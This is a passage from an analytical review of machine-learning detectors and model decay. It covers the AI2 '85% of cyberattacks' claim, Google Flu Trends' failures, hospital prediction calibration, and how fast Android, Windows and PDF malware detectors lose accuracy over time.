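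The second piece of evidence is an experiment with a neural network which, according to Wirkuttis and Klein, showed that 90% of malware could be detected in advance with little computing effort. *Using artificial neural networks to detect unknown computer worms* (Stopel, Moskovitch and colleagues, 2009) reports the experiment, which was on worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer. The researchers trained a network on measurements of computers' behaviour, then tested whether it could recognise a worm it had not seen before. With only five measured features, its average accuracy was 90%.

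That is a different result, because accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, for clean computers as well as infected ones. If half of the measurements come from infected computers, a detector with 90% accuracy might catch every infection but wrongly flag 20% of the clean measurements, or it might catch 80% of the infections and raise no false alarms. The study also covered only worms. The network detected them from the computer's own behaviour, so a worm was already running by the time it could be found, which makes "in advance" misleading.

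The group's experiments were small. In *Application of artificial neural networks techniques to computer worm detection* (2006), Stopel and four colleagues infected several computers with seven worms. A companion study, *Improving worm detection with artificial neural networks* (2006), used five worms and 323 measurements. In the 2009 paper, Stopel and colleagues thank one colleague for supplying the worms and creating the data sets. An "unknown" worm in such a test is one that the researchers kept out of the training data. It need not be newer than the others or built to escape detection. Another paper on the same approach, *Detection of unknown computer worms based on behavioral classification of the host*, warns that differences in hardware, software and user activity may affect the detector. This warning also applies to harmless drift, since a clean computer can behave differently after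 its owner installs a new program.

### Where the 85% came from

The article's boldest claim is that a security platform using a deep neural network could predict cyberattacks 85% of the time. Wirkuttis and Klein cite an iTechPost news story from 21 April 2016 for this. They don't name the platform, but it is almost certainly AI2, a joint project of MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) and the startup PatternEx. CSAIL announced AI2 that month under the headline *System predicts 85 percent of cyber-attacks using input from human experts*, and Fierce Sensors' *Artificial Intelligence Could Help Predict Cyberattacks* describes AI2 in nearly the same words Wirkuttis and Klein use for the platform.

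The technical paper, *AI2* by Veeramachaneni, Arnaldo and colleagues, uses three months of logs from a large online platform, totalling 3.6 billion lines. The attacks it describes are mostly fraud, such as taking over other people's accounts or opening new ones with stolen credit cards. The AI2 system summarises each user's behaviour over 24 hours in 24 numbers, such as the number of successful logins and the shortest time between logging in and checking out.

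Every day the system goes through a cycle:

1. Two models score the day's users. One is an outlier detector, which measures how unusual each user's behaviour is. The other is a classifier, which estimates from earlier labels how likely the behaviour is to be an attack.
2. The system shows an analyst $k$ users, half of them the highest-scoring from the outlier detector and half from the classifier.
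3. The analyst labels each of them as normal or as a type of attack, and the new labels $L_t$ join all the earlier ones, so that $D_t = D_{t-1} \cup L_t$.
4. The system trains both models again and uses the new versions the next day.

This is a form of active learning, in which a program chooses the examples that a person labels. The outlier detector can flag kinds of attack that nobody has labelled, and the classifier can learn that some unusual behaviour is harmless. The system starts with no labels, so at first it has to rely on outliers alone.

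Neural networks play only a small part in this. The outlier score is the average of three methods. One of them estimates how probable each combination of features is and treats improbable ones as outliers. Another compresses the features with principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, and checks how well it can restore them. The third does the same with a small neural network, whose three hidden layers have 12, 6 and 12 units when there are 24 features. It learns to reproduce its own input, and the error for a user with features $x_j$ and reproduced values $r_j$ is

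$$e = \sum_{j=1}^{24} (x_j - r_j)^2.$$

The error is large for behaviour unlike most of the data. Calling the whole of AI2 a deep neural network is wrong. Its neural network has three hidden layers, which might count as deep under a loose definition, but it contributes only a third of the outlier score. The part of AI2 that learned from the analysts was a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees by voting.

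### Predicting or detecting

AI2 scored behaviour that the logs had already recorded, so in ordinary language it detected attacks. Machine learning researchers often say that a model "predicts" a label when they mean only that it gives an answer for a new example, even if the event is over. Veeramachaneni and colleagues use the word this way, although one caption in their paper also claims that the model can predict whether attacks will occur in the following days. MIT's press text, republished by the World Economic Forum as *Could artificial intelligence help us predict cyber attacks more accurately?*, says in one place that AI2 can predict 85% of attacks and in another that it can detect 85%. Wired was more careful, reporting in a passage quoted by MIT News that the system and a human analyst together identify 86% of attacks.

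AI2 could give early warning in one sense. Someone who takes over accounts usually begins by trying many stolen passwords and later commits fraud with the ones that work, so a detector that notices the first stage can prevent the second. Wirkuttis and Klein want this kind of early detection, and they divide an attack into phases partly to show where a defender could interrupt it. But the 85% is the share of known attacks that AI2 showed to an analyst, not the share it found before any harm was done.

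The figure also describes a single week. In the twelfth and last week, with 200 alerts a day, AI2 caught 86.8% of the known attacks. Veeramachaneni and colleagues report a detection rate for each week, and these rates can be converted back into numbers of attacks, which add up to the 318 in their data:

| Weeks | Known attacks | AI2 caught | Outlier detection alone caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 86 | 25 (29%) | 22 (26%) |
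| 5 to 8 | 97 | 59 (61%) | 22 (23%) |
| 9 to 12 | 135 | 106 (79%) | 27 (20%) |
| All twelve | 318 | 190 (60%) | 71 (22%) |
| Week 12 alone | 38 | 33 (87%) | 3 (8%) |

Over the whole period, AI2 caught 60% of the attacks. The last week was its best and the outlier detector's second worst, so the tenfold advantage that Veeramachaneni and colleagues report for that week is unrepresentative, and they acknowledge that the average was lower. AI2's 87% detection rate that week is also uncertain because there were only 38 attacks, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 73% to 94%. Still, AI2 improved greatly over the three months, while the outlier detector did not improve comparably.

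To get these results, analysts would have examined 1,400 alerts in week 12 to find 33 attacks, about 42 per attack. At 50 alerts a day, AI2 caught 13 of the 38 attacks in the last week, about a third, though MIT's press text suggests that an analyst might need to look at only 30 or 40 events a day after a short time. The claim that AI2 cuts false positives fivefold rests on a comparison between different workloads. AI2 with 200 alerts a day had a false positive rate of 4.4%, whereas outlier detection alone needed 1,000 alerts, with a rate above 22%, to catch 74% of that week's attacks. When both systems show the same number of alerts, their false positive rates are almost equal.

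The test may also have been easier than real use. Veeramachaneni and colleagues call it a deployment in some places and a simulation in others. If they replayed old logs and took the labels from attacks the company already knew about, the "analyst" never made a mistake. They acknowledge that some attacks probably went unreported, and these count as normal behaviour in the data. Security Intelligence's *With AI2, Machine Learning and Analysts Come Together to Impress* was favourable about the results but likewise concluded that machine learning needs human oversight to succeed.

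### What AI2 says about change

AI2 is the only one of the three systems here that clearly kept learning in use, and it did so from new human labels each day. It is harder to tell whether this helped it follow changing attacks. By week 12 it had more labels as well as newer ones, and more labels would have improved the classifier even if the attacks had not changed. To separate the two effects, Veeramachaneni and colleagues would have had to stop updating one copy of the system, say after week 8, and compare it with a copy that kept updating. They did compare a version that began with 28 days of old labels with one that began with none. With 100 alerts a day, the first caught 211 attacks and the second 143, but by the last week the two classifiers were about equally good. That could be because the old labels had gone out of date or because the second version had collected enough of its own.

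AI2 also keeps every label it has collected, so if an attack changes, the old examples stay in the training data beside the new ones. A random forest can often learn both versions, but the old labels may do harm if behaviour that used to be a sign of fraud becomes normal, because they then contradict the new ones.

Veeramachaneni and colleagues were certain that learned models need updating. They list constantly evolving attacks among the main problems of the security industry, and write that attackers change their behaviour, "making said models irrelevant", by which they mean classifiers trained on labelled attacks. Wirkuttis and Klein pass over this weakness when they offer learning as the remedy for rigid rules, although it appears on the first page of the study behind their most impressive figure.

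Wirkuttis and Klein may also have relied on AI2 for their doubts. They cite a Computerworld article of 18 April 2016, *A.I. + Humans = Serious Cybersecurity*, for the statement that security systems still need people, and its title and date suggest that it was about AI2. PatternEx continued to promote the idea of a partnership between people and machines. In the World Economic Forum's *A human-machine collaboration to defend against cyberattacks* (2020), Arnaldo says that the company designed its system for a customer's existing experts, who know their own data best.

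## Decay where nobody attacks the model: flu forecasts and hospital predictions, 2008 to 2026

Learned models get worse even where nobody is trying to fool them. Veeramachaneni and colleagues blamed attackers for making such models irrelevant, but attackers may be only part of the reason a malware detector loses accuracy. Flu forecasts and hospital predictions give some idea of how much accuracy a model can lose without an attacker.

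### Fifty million searches, four winters

Google launched Google Flu Trends in November 2008 to estimate the amount of flu in the United States from people's searches. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already published the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, but its figures came out one to two weeks late, while Google's estimates were about a day old.

The engineers took the 50 million most common searches and let the data choose among them. For each search they calculated $Q(t)$, its share of all searches in a region in week $t$, and fitted it to the CDC's share of doctor visits, $I(t)$:

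$$\operatorname{logit} I(t) = \alpha \, \operatorname{logit} Q(t) + \varepsilon, \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

They fitted this equation to three quarters of the weeks and checked how closely its estimates followed the CDC's figures in the remaining quarter. They did this in nine regions and ranked the searches by their average correlation. Combining the top 45 searches worked better than combining any other number, so the final model used their total share as $Q(t)$. On 42 later weeks not used to build the model, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

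The training data had 1,152 points (128 weeks in each of nine regions) but covered only four winters, and many searches rise every winter for reasons unrelated to flu. "High school basketball" was among the 100 searches that best matched the flu data, though not among the 45 chosen for the model. *The Parable of Google Flu*, a 2014 article in *Science* by David Lazer and three colleagues, calls the first version "part flu detector, part winter detector". The 42 test weeks could hardly have revealed this problem, because they contained one more ordinary winter.

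### One epidemic missed, another exaggerated

Swine flu, a new strain, reached the United States in the spring of 2009. At the peak of the first wave, 2.7% of doctor visits were for flu-like illness, but Flu Trends estimated 1.5% (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013, *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*). Over the whole wave, its estimates included only about 3% of the illness above the normal seasonal level.

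Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, looked for the reason in the searches. Most of them worked at Google and could see which terms the model used. Nearly half of its search volume concerned complications of flu, such as bronchitis and pneumonia. In 2009 people made fewer of these searches than in earlier seasons with the same amount of flu, whereas searches for "symptoms of flu" kept pace with the illness. This was concept drift in the strict sense, and it made the model's input look like that of a spring with little flu.

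The CDC's figures may have shifted too. Cook and colleagues cite evidence that people with mild symptoms went to the doctor more readily in the first weeks of the pandemic, which would raise the share of visits for flu-like illness even if the amount of flu didn't change.

In September 2009 Google replaced the model with one that used about 160 searches, only 11 of them from the old list. For the first wave, the old model's estimates had a correlation of 0.29 with the CDC's figures and the new model's had 0.95, but the new model had been trained on that wave, so the comparison didn't test it. It did well in the autumn, when it estimated the peak at 7.1% of visits and the CDC's figure was 7.7%.

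Google Flu Trends later overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013. In the winter of 2012/13 it put the peak at 10.6% of visits, while the CDC reported 6.1%. The weekly ups and downs still matched well that season, with an $R^2$ of 0.90 in Olson and colleagues' analysis. Correlation, the measure Google had used to choose its search terms, doesn't change when every estimate is too high by the same proportion.

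Google's engineers thought that heavy press coverage had led healthy people to search for flu. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) doubted this in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*. Google's flu estimate for the first week of 2012 was already about 65% too high, a year before that coverage, and the same model had handled the press coverage of bird flu in 2005/06 and swine flu in 2009.

*The Parable of Google Flu* suggests that Google's changes to its search engine were a more likely cause. In June 2011 Google reported that it had started suggesting additional searches, so someone who looked up flu might next look up flu treatments. In February 2012 it reported that searches for symptoms such as "fever" and "cough" now returned possible diagnoses, which could lead people to search for the difference between flu and a cold. Both kinds of follow-up search rose and fell with the errors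 of Flu Trends. The timing of the changes also fits, but the evidence is circumstantial. Google never published its list of search terms, so outsiders could not check whether it included the affected searches.

### Last week's number

Past CDC reports gave more accurate estimates of current flu levels than Google's current search data did. The table gives the average error of three kinds of estimate, in percentage points of doctor visits. *The Parable of Google Flu* and its sequel used CDC figures at least two weeks old, adjusted for the time of year. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, predicted that each week's figure would equal the previous week's.

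| Comparison | Flu Trends | Past CDC figures | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Parable of Google Flu* | 0.486 | 0.311 | 0.232 |
| Lazer and colleagues, 2013/14 season | 0.211 | 0.233 | 0.085 |
| Katsikopoulos and colleagues, 2007 to 2015 | 0.38 | 0.20 | not tested |

Google updated Flu Trends again before the 2013/14 season. This reduced the overestimates, but the estimated peak was still about 30% too high. With only 30 weeks of data, none of the differences in that season's row is statistically significant. The last row makes the simple rule look slightly better than it was because it uses the CDC's revised figures. With the figures first published, where they are still available, the errors are 0.42 for Flu Trends and 0.27 for the rule.

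Katsikopoulos and colleagues credit the rule's simplicity. In a reply, Castle (2021), in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, argues that the real advantage is adaptability. Suppose that the weekly figure varies around a level $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2$, independently from week to week, and that a model has learned $\mu$ correctly. If the level moves to $\mu^*$, the model's mean squared error becomes

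$$\sigma^2 + (\mu^* - \mu)^2$$

and stays there until someone retrains it. The last-value rule makes the large error once. From the next week its mean squared error is $2\sigma^2$, double the minimum because last week's random variation is now part of the forecast. The rule therefore does better after any shift larger than $\sigma$, and worse if nothing changes. It also lags behind a fast-growing epidemic, as Castle points out.

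Her explanation fits the evidence better. A complicated model can adapt if it receives new answers, and the combined estimates in the table had the smallest errors even though they are more complicated than either of their components. Google reached a similar conclusion. Stefansen (2014), in *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine*, explains that the company had retrained the original model once a year and had not used CDC data during the season, and that the new version would use these data as they arrived. Google closed the public site in August 2015 and passed its search data to research groups (*The Next Chapter for Flu Trends*, 2015).

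Few makers of malware detectors could copy this remedy. The CDC reported actual flu levels within a week or two, whereas Joyce and colleagues waited at least 90 days for malware labels they could trust.

### Ageing models on purpose

Flu Trends is one famous failure, and people may remember it because it was unusual. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, looked for the same problem in 32 more ordinary data sets. These covered flight delays at US airports (15 data sets), next-day share prices (11), hospital patients' waiting times (4) and the weather in Basel (2). They tried four standard methods on each data set (a linear model, a random forest, boosted trees and a neural network), for a total of 128 pairs of model and data.

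For each pair they ran 20,000 trials. In every trial they picked a random date $t_0$, trained a model on the year before it and tested the model on data from $dT$ days later. They compared its mean squared error (MSE) then with its error when new:

$$E_{rel}(dT) = \frac{MSE(t_0 + dT)}{MSE(t_0)}.$$

A value of 2 means the error has doubled. Because the starting dates varied, one bad calendar month could not by itself produce a steady rise in error with age.

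Vela and colleagues report degradation in 91% of the pairs. In some, the error rose slowly at a roughly constant rate. In others, it stayed low for a year or more and then rose sharply, although nothing in the data visibly changed at that point. On one data set, a neural network failed this way while the linear model stayed accurate for years. Some models' typical error hardly changed while the gap between their good and bad results widened, so the average did not reveal that they were becoming less reliable. Some errors followed a yearly cycle. This cycle was much stronger in a neural network trained on three months of weather data than in one trained on a full year, presumably because three months did not cover every season.

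The 91% applies to the models tested, not to models in general. Vela and colleagues do not say how large a rise counted as degradation, and 26 of the 32 data sets cover airports and shares. One snowstorm or market fall can affect many of those 26 at once, so they are far from independent. Traders also compete with each other over shares, so some of this decay involved opponents. But Vela and colleagues excluded data with abrupt changes and models that predicted poorly from the start, so an obvious shock or a bad model does not explain the decay.

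If new examples come from exactly the same distribution as the old ones, a fixed model's expected error stays the same however old the model is. Vela and colleagues suggest that the true causes of decay lie in the models and not in the data, but this cannot be right as it stands, because something in the data must have changed even if a plot of the target variable looked steady. The experiment does support the claim that models differ greatly in how much a given change hurts them. A random forest, for example, predicts an average of values from its training data, so it can never predict a share price above the highest one in its training year. If the share climbs gently past that price, the forest's predictions will be too low, but a linear model that has learned to stay near yesterday's price can still predict well.

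### Children in the emergency department

Hospitals often need a probability, not just a yes or no. A model is well calibrated if, when it gives patients a 20% chance of admission, about 20% of them are admitted. Calibration can worsen even while the model ranks patients in the right order.

*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* compares a model retrained every week with one left unchanged, in a simulation on real hospital data from several years that included major disruptions. The Brier score was 0.113 with weekly retraining and 0.123 without, a modest difference. This score is the average of $(p - y)^2$, where $p$ is the predicted probability and $y$ is 1 if the child was admitted and 0 otherwise. The expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual rates, was 0.031 with retraining and 0.052 without.

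The calibration intercept, which should be 0, was 0.034 with weekly retraining and 0.321 without. On the usual definition, a positive intercept means that the model's probabilities are too low. At 0.321, a predicted 20% would correspond to an actual rate of about 26%. This error would matter little to a doctor who only wants to know which child is most likely to need a bed, but a manager who adds up the probabilities to decide how many beds to keep free would regularly run short.

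Some drops in accuracy are much larger but harder to interpret. *Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections* describes a model of antibiotic-resistant infections built on data from 2020 to 2023. The model's Brier score (lower is better) was 0.088 in cross-validation within that period and 0.326 on patients from 2024. Giving every patient a 50% chance would have scored 0.25. The paper points to new strains and changed antibiotic policies, but also to the training set of only 210 cases, which could have produced a poor model even if nothing had changed.

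Many medical studies cannot detect decay. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database* reviews ten studies that used records from 2010 to 2018 and finds that none trained a model on earlier years and tested it on later ones. The database also shifts each patient's dates to protect privacy, which makes such a test difficult.

Hospitals monitoring a model in use, like security teams, are short of confirmed outcomes to check its predictions against. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision-Making Workflows* reports that US and European regulators encourage hospitals to watch for falling performance but do not specify how. Hospitals can track a model's inputs and outputs without waiting for outcomes, but may then miss changes that matter to patients. Tracking outcomes is more direct, but they may not be readily available. *AEGIS* proposes fixed rules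 for responding to monitoring results and tests them on sepsis prediction (sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection). Each new round of data gets a drift score, and a score between 0.30 and 0.70 leads to conditional approval, under which the model stays in use with closer monitoring. Such a test can show that the rules respond to drift, but not that they improve patients' outcomes.

### Three causes of decay

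The population may have changed. Swine flu spread in spring instead of winter, and new bacterial strains may have reached the hospital in 2024. Training on recent examples helps with this kind of change if the examples arrive in time.

The way illness is measured may have changed, rather than the illness itself. Google's search suggestions altered what people searched for, whether or not more of them were ill. The labels a model learns from can change too. In 2016 medical experts published a new definition of sepsis, so the same patient could count as a case under one definition but not the other. Retraining on a mixture of old and new records may then give a model contradictory labels. Relabeling the old records under the new definition would be better where they contain enough detail.

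People may also have acted on the prediction. For example, if a sepsis alarm leads doctors to treat a patient early and the treatment prevents sepsis, the alarm is recorded as false.

Security data can change in all these ways without any attacker adapting to a detector. Harmless apps change with each version of Android, and antivirus companies revise the verdicts that serve as labels. A fall in a detector's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that attackers have adapted until somebody separates out these other changes, as Chow and colleagues partly did for the Android apps they studied.

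## Measuring how fast security detectors decay, 2017 to 2026

Most malware researchers could not say how much accuracy their detectors lost over time, because their usual test does not measure it. Galen and Steele (2021), in *The Effect of Training Set Timeframe on Future Performance*, point out that almost no earlier study of malware detectors reported how a model did on later files. In the usual test, on the oldest 15,000 files in a collection of Windows programs from 2012 to 2018, their own random forest classified 99.55% correctly. A score like that is a poor guide to how the detector will do a year later.

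The usual test is ten-fold cross-validation. A researcher shuffles the data, splits it into ten parts, trains a model on nine and tests it on the tenth. The researcher repeats this until every part has been the test set once, then averages the ten results.

Shuffling puts files of every date into both the training and the test data. Suppose a malware family first appears in 2018 and contributes 20 files to a collection that starts in 2014. If one of these files is in the test data, the model has almost certainly trained on some of the other 19, because the chance that all of them are also in the test data is about 1 in $10^{19}$. A detector built in 2014 and still in use in 2018 would have been trained on none of them.

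### Rules for a realistic test

*TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) measured how much difference this makes. It extends a 2019 conference paper of the same name and uses 259,230 Android apps from AndroZoo, a large research archive. The apps date from 2014 to 2018, and about 10% of them are malware.

They rebuilt two well-known detectors, Drebin and DeepDrebin. Both start from a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether an app asks for a certain permission or calls a certain system function. Drebin gives each feature a weight and flags an app if the total weight of its features passes a threshold. DeepDrebin feeds the same features into a neural network. The original studies of both detectors split their data randomly into training and test sets.

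Kan and colleagues set three conditions for a realistic test:

1. Every training app must be older than every test app.
2. The malicious and harmless apps in each test period must come from the same dates. If all the malware dates from 2014 and all the harmless apps from 2018, a model can score well by checking for a system function that Android introduced in 2016.
3. The share of malware in the test data must be close to the share in actual use. Estimates for Android ran from about 6% to 16%, and Kan and colleagues settled on 10%.

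Other researchers had already proposed the first rule. The third rule matters because a larger share of malware raises precision, as in the earlier example of label shift, and therefore raises F1. A detector that catches 40% of malware and wrongly flags 2% of harmless apps has an F1 of 0.51 if 10% of the apps are malicious and 0.57 if 90% are.

The table gives F1 scores for both detectors with and without the correct time order. The percentages are the share of malware in both the training and test data.

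| Test | Drebin, 10% | DeepDrebin, 10% | Drebin, 90% | DeepDrebin, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ten-fold split | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 to 2018 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

Both detectors look nearly perfect with a random split and too much malware, but neither reaches an F1 of 0.5 when all three rules are followed. Breaking a rule can also lower a detector's score. When Kan and colleagues took malware and harmless apps from different years, Drebin's F1 dropped to 0.30, presumably because it had learned to recognise the age of an app.

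### The area under time

A single score for four years of data does not reveal when the detector got worse. Kan and colleagues therefore calculate a score for each month and summarise the resulting curve by the area under it, which they call the area under time, or AUT. For a measure $P$, such as F1, with values $P_1, \dots, P_N$ in $N$ successive months,

$$\text{AUT}(P, N) = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} \frac{P_{k+1} + P_k}{2}.$$

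Suppose a detector's F1 is 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 in its first four months. The averages of neighbouring months are 0.85, 0.75 and 0.6, and the average of those three numbers is the AUT, 0.73. This is close to the ordinary average of the four months, 0.725, but the first and last months count half as much as the others. A detector that was perfect every month would score 1.

These are the values for the two Android detectors, trained on 2014 and never updated:

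| | Random split (F1) | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.49 |

In the 2019 paper, a neural network called DeepDrebin seemed to decay more slowly than older methods. With two more years of data, it was ahead only in 2016.

The decline is less steady when measured over shorter periods. Drebin's AUT was 0.75 in the first three months, 0.10 below its score on the random split. The model had had little time to become outdated, so much of this gap probably exists because the random split inflated its score. Its AUT was 0.74 in each of the next two quarters, then fell to 0.62 and 0.50. It later dropped to 0.31, recovered to 0.55 and ended at 0.14 in the last quarter of 2018.

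The AUT for the whole period does not show any of this. A detector that scored 0.9 for two years and 0.1 for the next two would also get 0.50, but its owner could have used it safely for the first two. Kan and colleagues now recommend calculating the AUT over several shorter periods as well.

Most of the early loss was in recall. For two years the detectors missed more and more malware while their precision held steady. Drebin could have caught more of the later malware, but only with many more false alarms. When Kan and colleagues raised the share of malware in its training data from 10% to 95%, its average monthly recall over the four years rose from 0.39 to 0.75, and its false alarms rose from 3,201 to 48,891.

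### Twelve years of Android apps

*LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) followed Android detectors for much longer. Its data set contains 1,008,381 apps, again from AndroZoo, covering every year from 2013 to 2025 except 2015, for which the archive had no usable entries. About 37% of the apps are malware, including 1,380 known families and many files that belong to no known family.

They trained four kinds of model on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each year to measure accuracy on data of about the same age. Without retraining the models, they then tested them on apps from 2016 and 2017 (the near period) and from 2018 to 2025 (the far period). The idea of near and far periods comes from AnoShift, a 2022 benchmark for detecting anomalies in network traffic.

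Haque and colleagues repeated the experiment on API Graph, an older collection of Android apps from 2012 to 2018, to see whether the results would be similar. They trained on data from 2012 and used 2013 for the first test, 2014 as the near period and 2015 to 2018 as the far period. The table gives percentages for LightGBM, which builds boosted decision trees like those used for EMBER.

| Data set and measure | First test | Near period | Far period |
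|---|---|---|---|
| LAMDA: F1 | 97.5 | 59.5 | 47.2 |
| LAMDA: malware missed | 1.7 | 50.5 | 64.1 |
| LAMDA: harmless apps flagged | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| API Graph: F1 | 86.0 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| API Graph: malware missed | 22.4 | 47.7 | 45.0 |
| API Graph: harmless apps flagged | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

On the LAMDA data, the share of malware the model missed rose from under 2% to nearly two thirds, while its false alarm rate halved. Given 1,000 malicious and 1,000 harmless apps, the model would have raised about 1,010 alarms at first and about 370 in the far period.

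Haque and colleagues suggest that false alarms stayed rare because harmless apps changed less than malware. Another possibility is that the model flagged fewer apps of both kinds because later apps had fewer of the features it had learned to associate with malware in 2013 and 2014.

An overly strict threshold explains only part of the loss. ROC-AUC, a different measure from AUT, is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen malicious app higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It doesn't depend on the threshold, and random guessing gives 50%. LightGBM's ROC-AUC fell from 99.6% to 74.1% in the near period and was 78.0% in the far period. The model still ranked apps better than chance years later, but a new threshold could not have restored its original accuracy.

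The other three models also started well and did badly later. In the far period their F1 scores ranged from 41.9 to 47.6, so the choice of learning method made little difference.

### Testing the LAMDA figures

The averages combine years with very different scores. In the near period, LightGBM's F1 of 59.5 has a standard deviation of 28.2. If nearly all of that spread comes from the difference between the two years, the model scored about 88 in 2016 and about 31 in 2017. Haque and colleagues report a sharp drop between those years. On that estimate, the detector was still fairly good two years after training but missed about four fifths of the malware a year later. Scores improved again from 2019 to 2022 before another sharp drop in 2024.

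The starting score of 97.5 is too high. The model trained on data from most of 2014 and was then tested on data from December 2013, which breaks the first rule of *TESSERACT*. The high share of malware also raised the score. Haque and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps so that models could learn from as many families as possible. If malware made up 10% of the apps and the rates of missed malware and false alarms stayed the same, F1 would fall from about 88 in the first test to about 60 in the near period and 49 in the far period. That is still a severe decline, but of about 40 points instead of 50.

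The last years cause the opposite problem, because AndroZoo had too little recent malware to fill the quotas. The data set includes only 794 malicious apps from 2024 and 23 from 2025, with more than 44,000 harmless ones in each year. At a false positive rate of 1.3%, the harmless apps of 2025 would produce about 580 false alarms, so even a detector that caught all 23 malicious apps would have an F1 of only 7. Yet 2025 counts as much in the far average as 2020, which has 46,355 malicious apps. Without 2025, the average could be as high as 54. The share of malware missed is a better measure here because it doesn't depend on the number of harmless apps, although a rate calculated from 23 apps is very unreliable.

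The labels are another possible source of error. LAMDA, like *TESSERACT*, counts an app as malicious if at least four antivirus products on VirusTotal flagged it and as harmless if none did. It leaves out the doubtful cases in between, as EMBER does.

Antivirus companies also withdraw some of their verdicts. When Haque and colleagues checked the malware again, 5.2% of the malicious apps from 2017 and 3.2% of those from 2018 were no longer flagged by any product. In every other year the figure was below 1%. Accuracy also collapsed in 2017, the year with the most withdrawn verdicts, and the two may be related. But withdrawn verdicts on about 5% of the malicious apps cannot explain why a detector misses most of them.

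Haque and colleagues also made ten versions of the data set, each with all the harmless apps but only the malware that a specific number of products had flagged, from 4 to 13. If doubtful labels were the main cause of the decline, the decline should be much smaller where many products agreed. Across the versions, LightGBM's F1 fell from between 0.69 and 0.86 in the first test to between 0.05 and 0.23 in the far period, with no clear improvement as agreement increased. All these scores are low partly because each version contains much less malware. Label errors are therefore unlikely to explain most of the loss.

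The milder results on API Graph are harder to interpret. Haque and colleagues conclude that LAMDA contains stronger drift, and it probably does, but the two experiments differ in other ways. On API Graph, even the first test used apps from the year after training, and the model already missed 22% of the malware, so some of the ageing had happened before the comparison began. API Graph's far period also ends six years after training, compared with eleven years for LAMDA. On both data sets, LightGBM missed about half of the malware in the near period.

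### Watching what apps do

Drebin and LAMDA both take their features from an app's files without running the app. Malware writers can disguise a file more easily than they can change what the program has to do, so a detector that observes behaviour might last longer. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 858,859 Android apps from 2013 to 2025. It described each app by the contents of its files, by its behaviour in a sandbox, and by a graph of which functions in its code call which others.

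The table gives LightGBM's F1 scores for each description and for the best combination. As in LAMDA, the model trained on early apps only.

| Description of the app | Same period as training | Near period | Far period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of files | 91.6 | 40.3 | 35.7 |
| Behaviour in a sandbox | 85.2 | 34.7 | 25.3 |
| Function-call graph | 91.5 | 32.6 | 29.8 |
| Best combination | 92.6 | 39.7 | 47.9 |

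Detectors that used behaviour recorded in a sandbox scored lower from the start than those that used file contents, and their scores fell at least as much. Sandbox records may age for different reasons, since apps contact new servers and some malware acts harmless when it detects a sandbox.

Kamol and colleagues emphasise that combining the descriptions helps over long periods, and in the far period it raised F1 by 12 points. But the table reports whichever combination did best in each period, whereas a defender would have to choose one in advance. In the near period, even the best combination was no better than file contents alone. In the far period, it had a lower ROC-AUC than file contents (79.1% compared with 84.0%), so it was not better at ranking malicious apps above harmless ones. The gain in F1 may come mainly from where the threshold happened to fall. It is also small compared with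 the differences between years, which have a standard deviation of 27 points.

McNdroid is not an independent check on LAMDA, because the two projects share several researchers, took their apps from the same archive and used the same rule for labels. LAMDA's list of features seems to draw on apps from all years. McNdroid avoids this weakness because Kamol and colleagues chose its file features from 2013 apps only, so the list contains no information from later years.

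### Windows programs and PDF files

Detectors for Windows programs seem to age more slowly. Kan and colleagues trained a model on EMBER files from the first three months of 2017 and tested it on the following 21 months. Its AUT was 0.80, compared with 0.61 for Drebin over its first 24 months.

One suggested explanation is that Windows malware changes more slowly than Android malware because Windows itself changes more slowly. But the two figures are not directly comparable. More than a third of the labelled Windows files were malicious, which raises F1. EMBER's labels also required ten times as many antivirus flags as the Android labels, so the Windows detector had to recognise only the most widely known malware.

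In *Measuring Concept Drift in Malware and Network Intrusion Detection Models*, a University of Illinois thesis, Zhang (2024) used the same data and found that the F1 score of an unchanged Windows model dropped by 17% at the start of 2018 and then stayed at the lower level. Anderson and Roth had intentionally put harder-to-detect malware into the 2018 files. The drop is therefore at least partly a result of how they built the data set, and it is not a reliable measure of how fast Windows detectors naturally age.

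The new files could still be classified. A model that Zhang retrained every month on the previous three months of files had an F1 of 0.93 at the end of 2018. The older model did worse because it had trained on an easier selection of malware.

PDF files gave the steadiest result. Kan and colleagues trained a random forest on four weeks of PDF files from 2012, and over the next ten weeks it had an AUT of 0.97. They suggest the stable PDF format as a likely reason, but acknowledge that ten weeks may be too short for drift to appear. Their Android results support the second explanation. Drebin's performance barely fell in its first nine months, so a ten-week test would have made Android look stable too.

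### Network traffic and shelf life

Ageing is harder to measure in network intrusion detectors. Researchers can collect dated apps from a public archive, but organisations seldom share real network traffic, as Sommer and Paxson noted.

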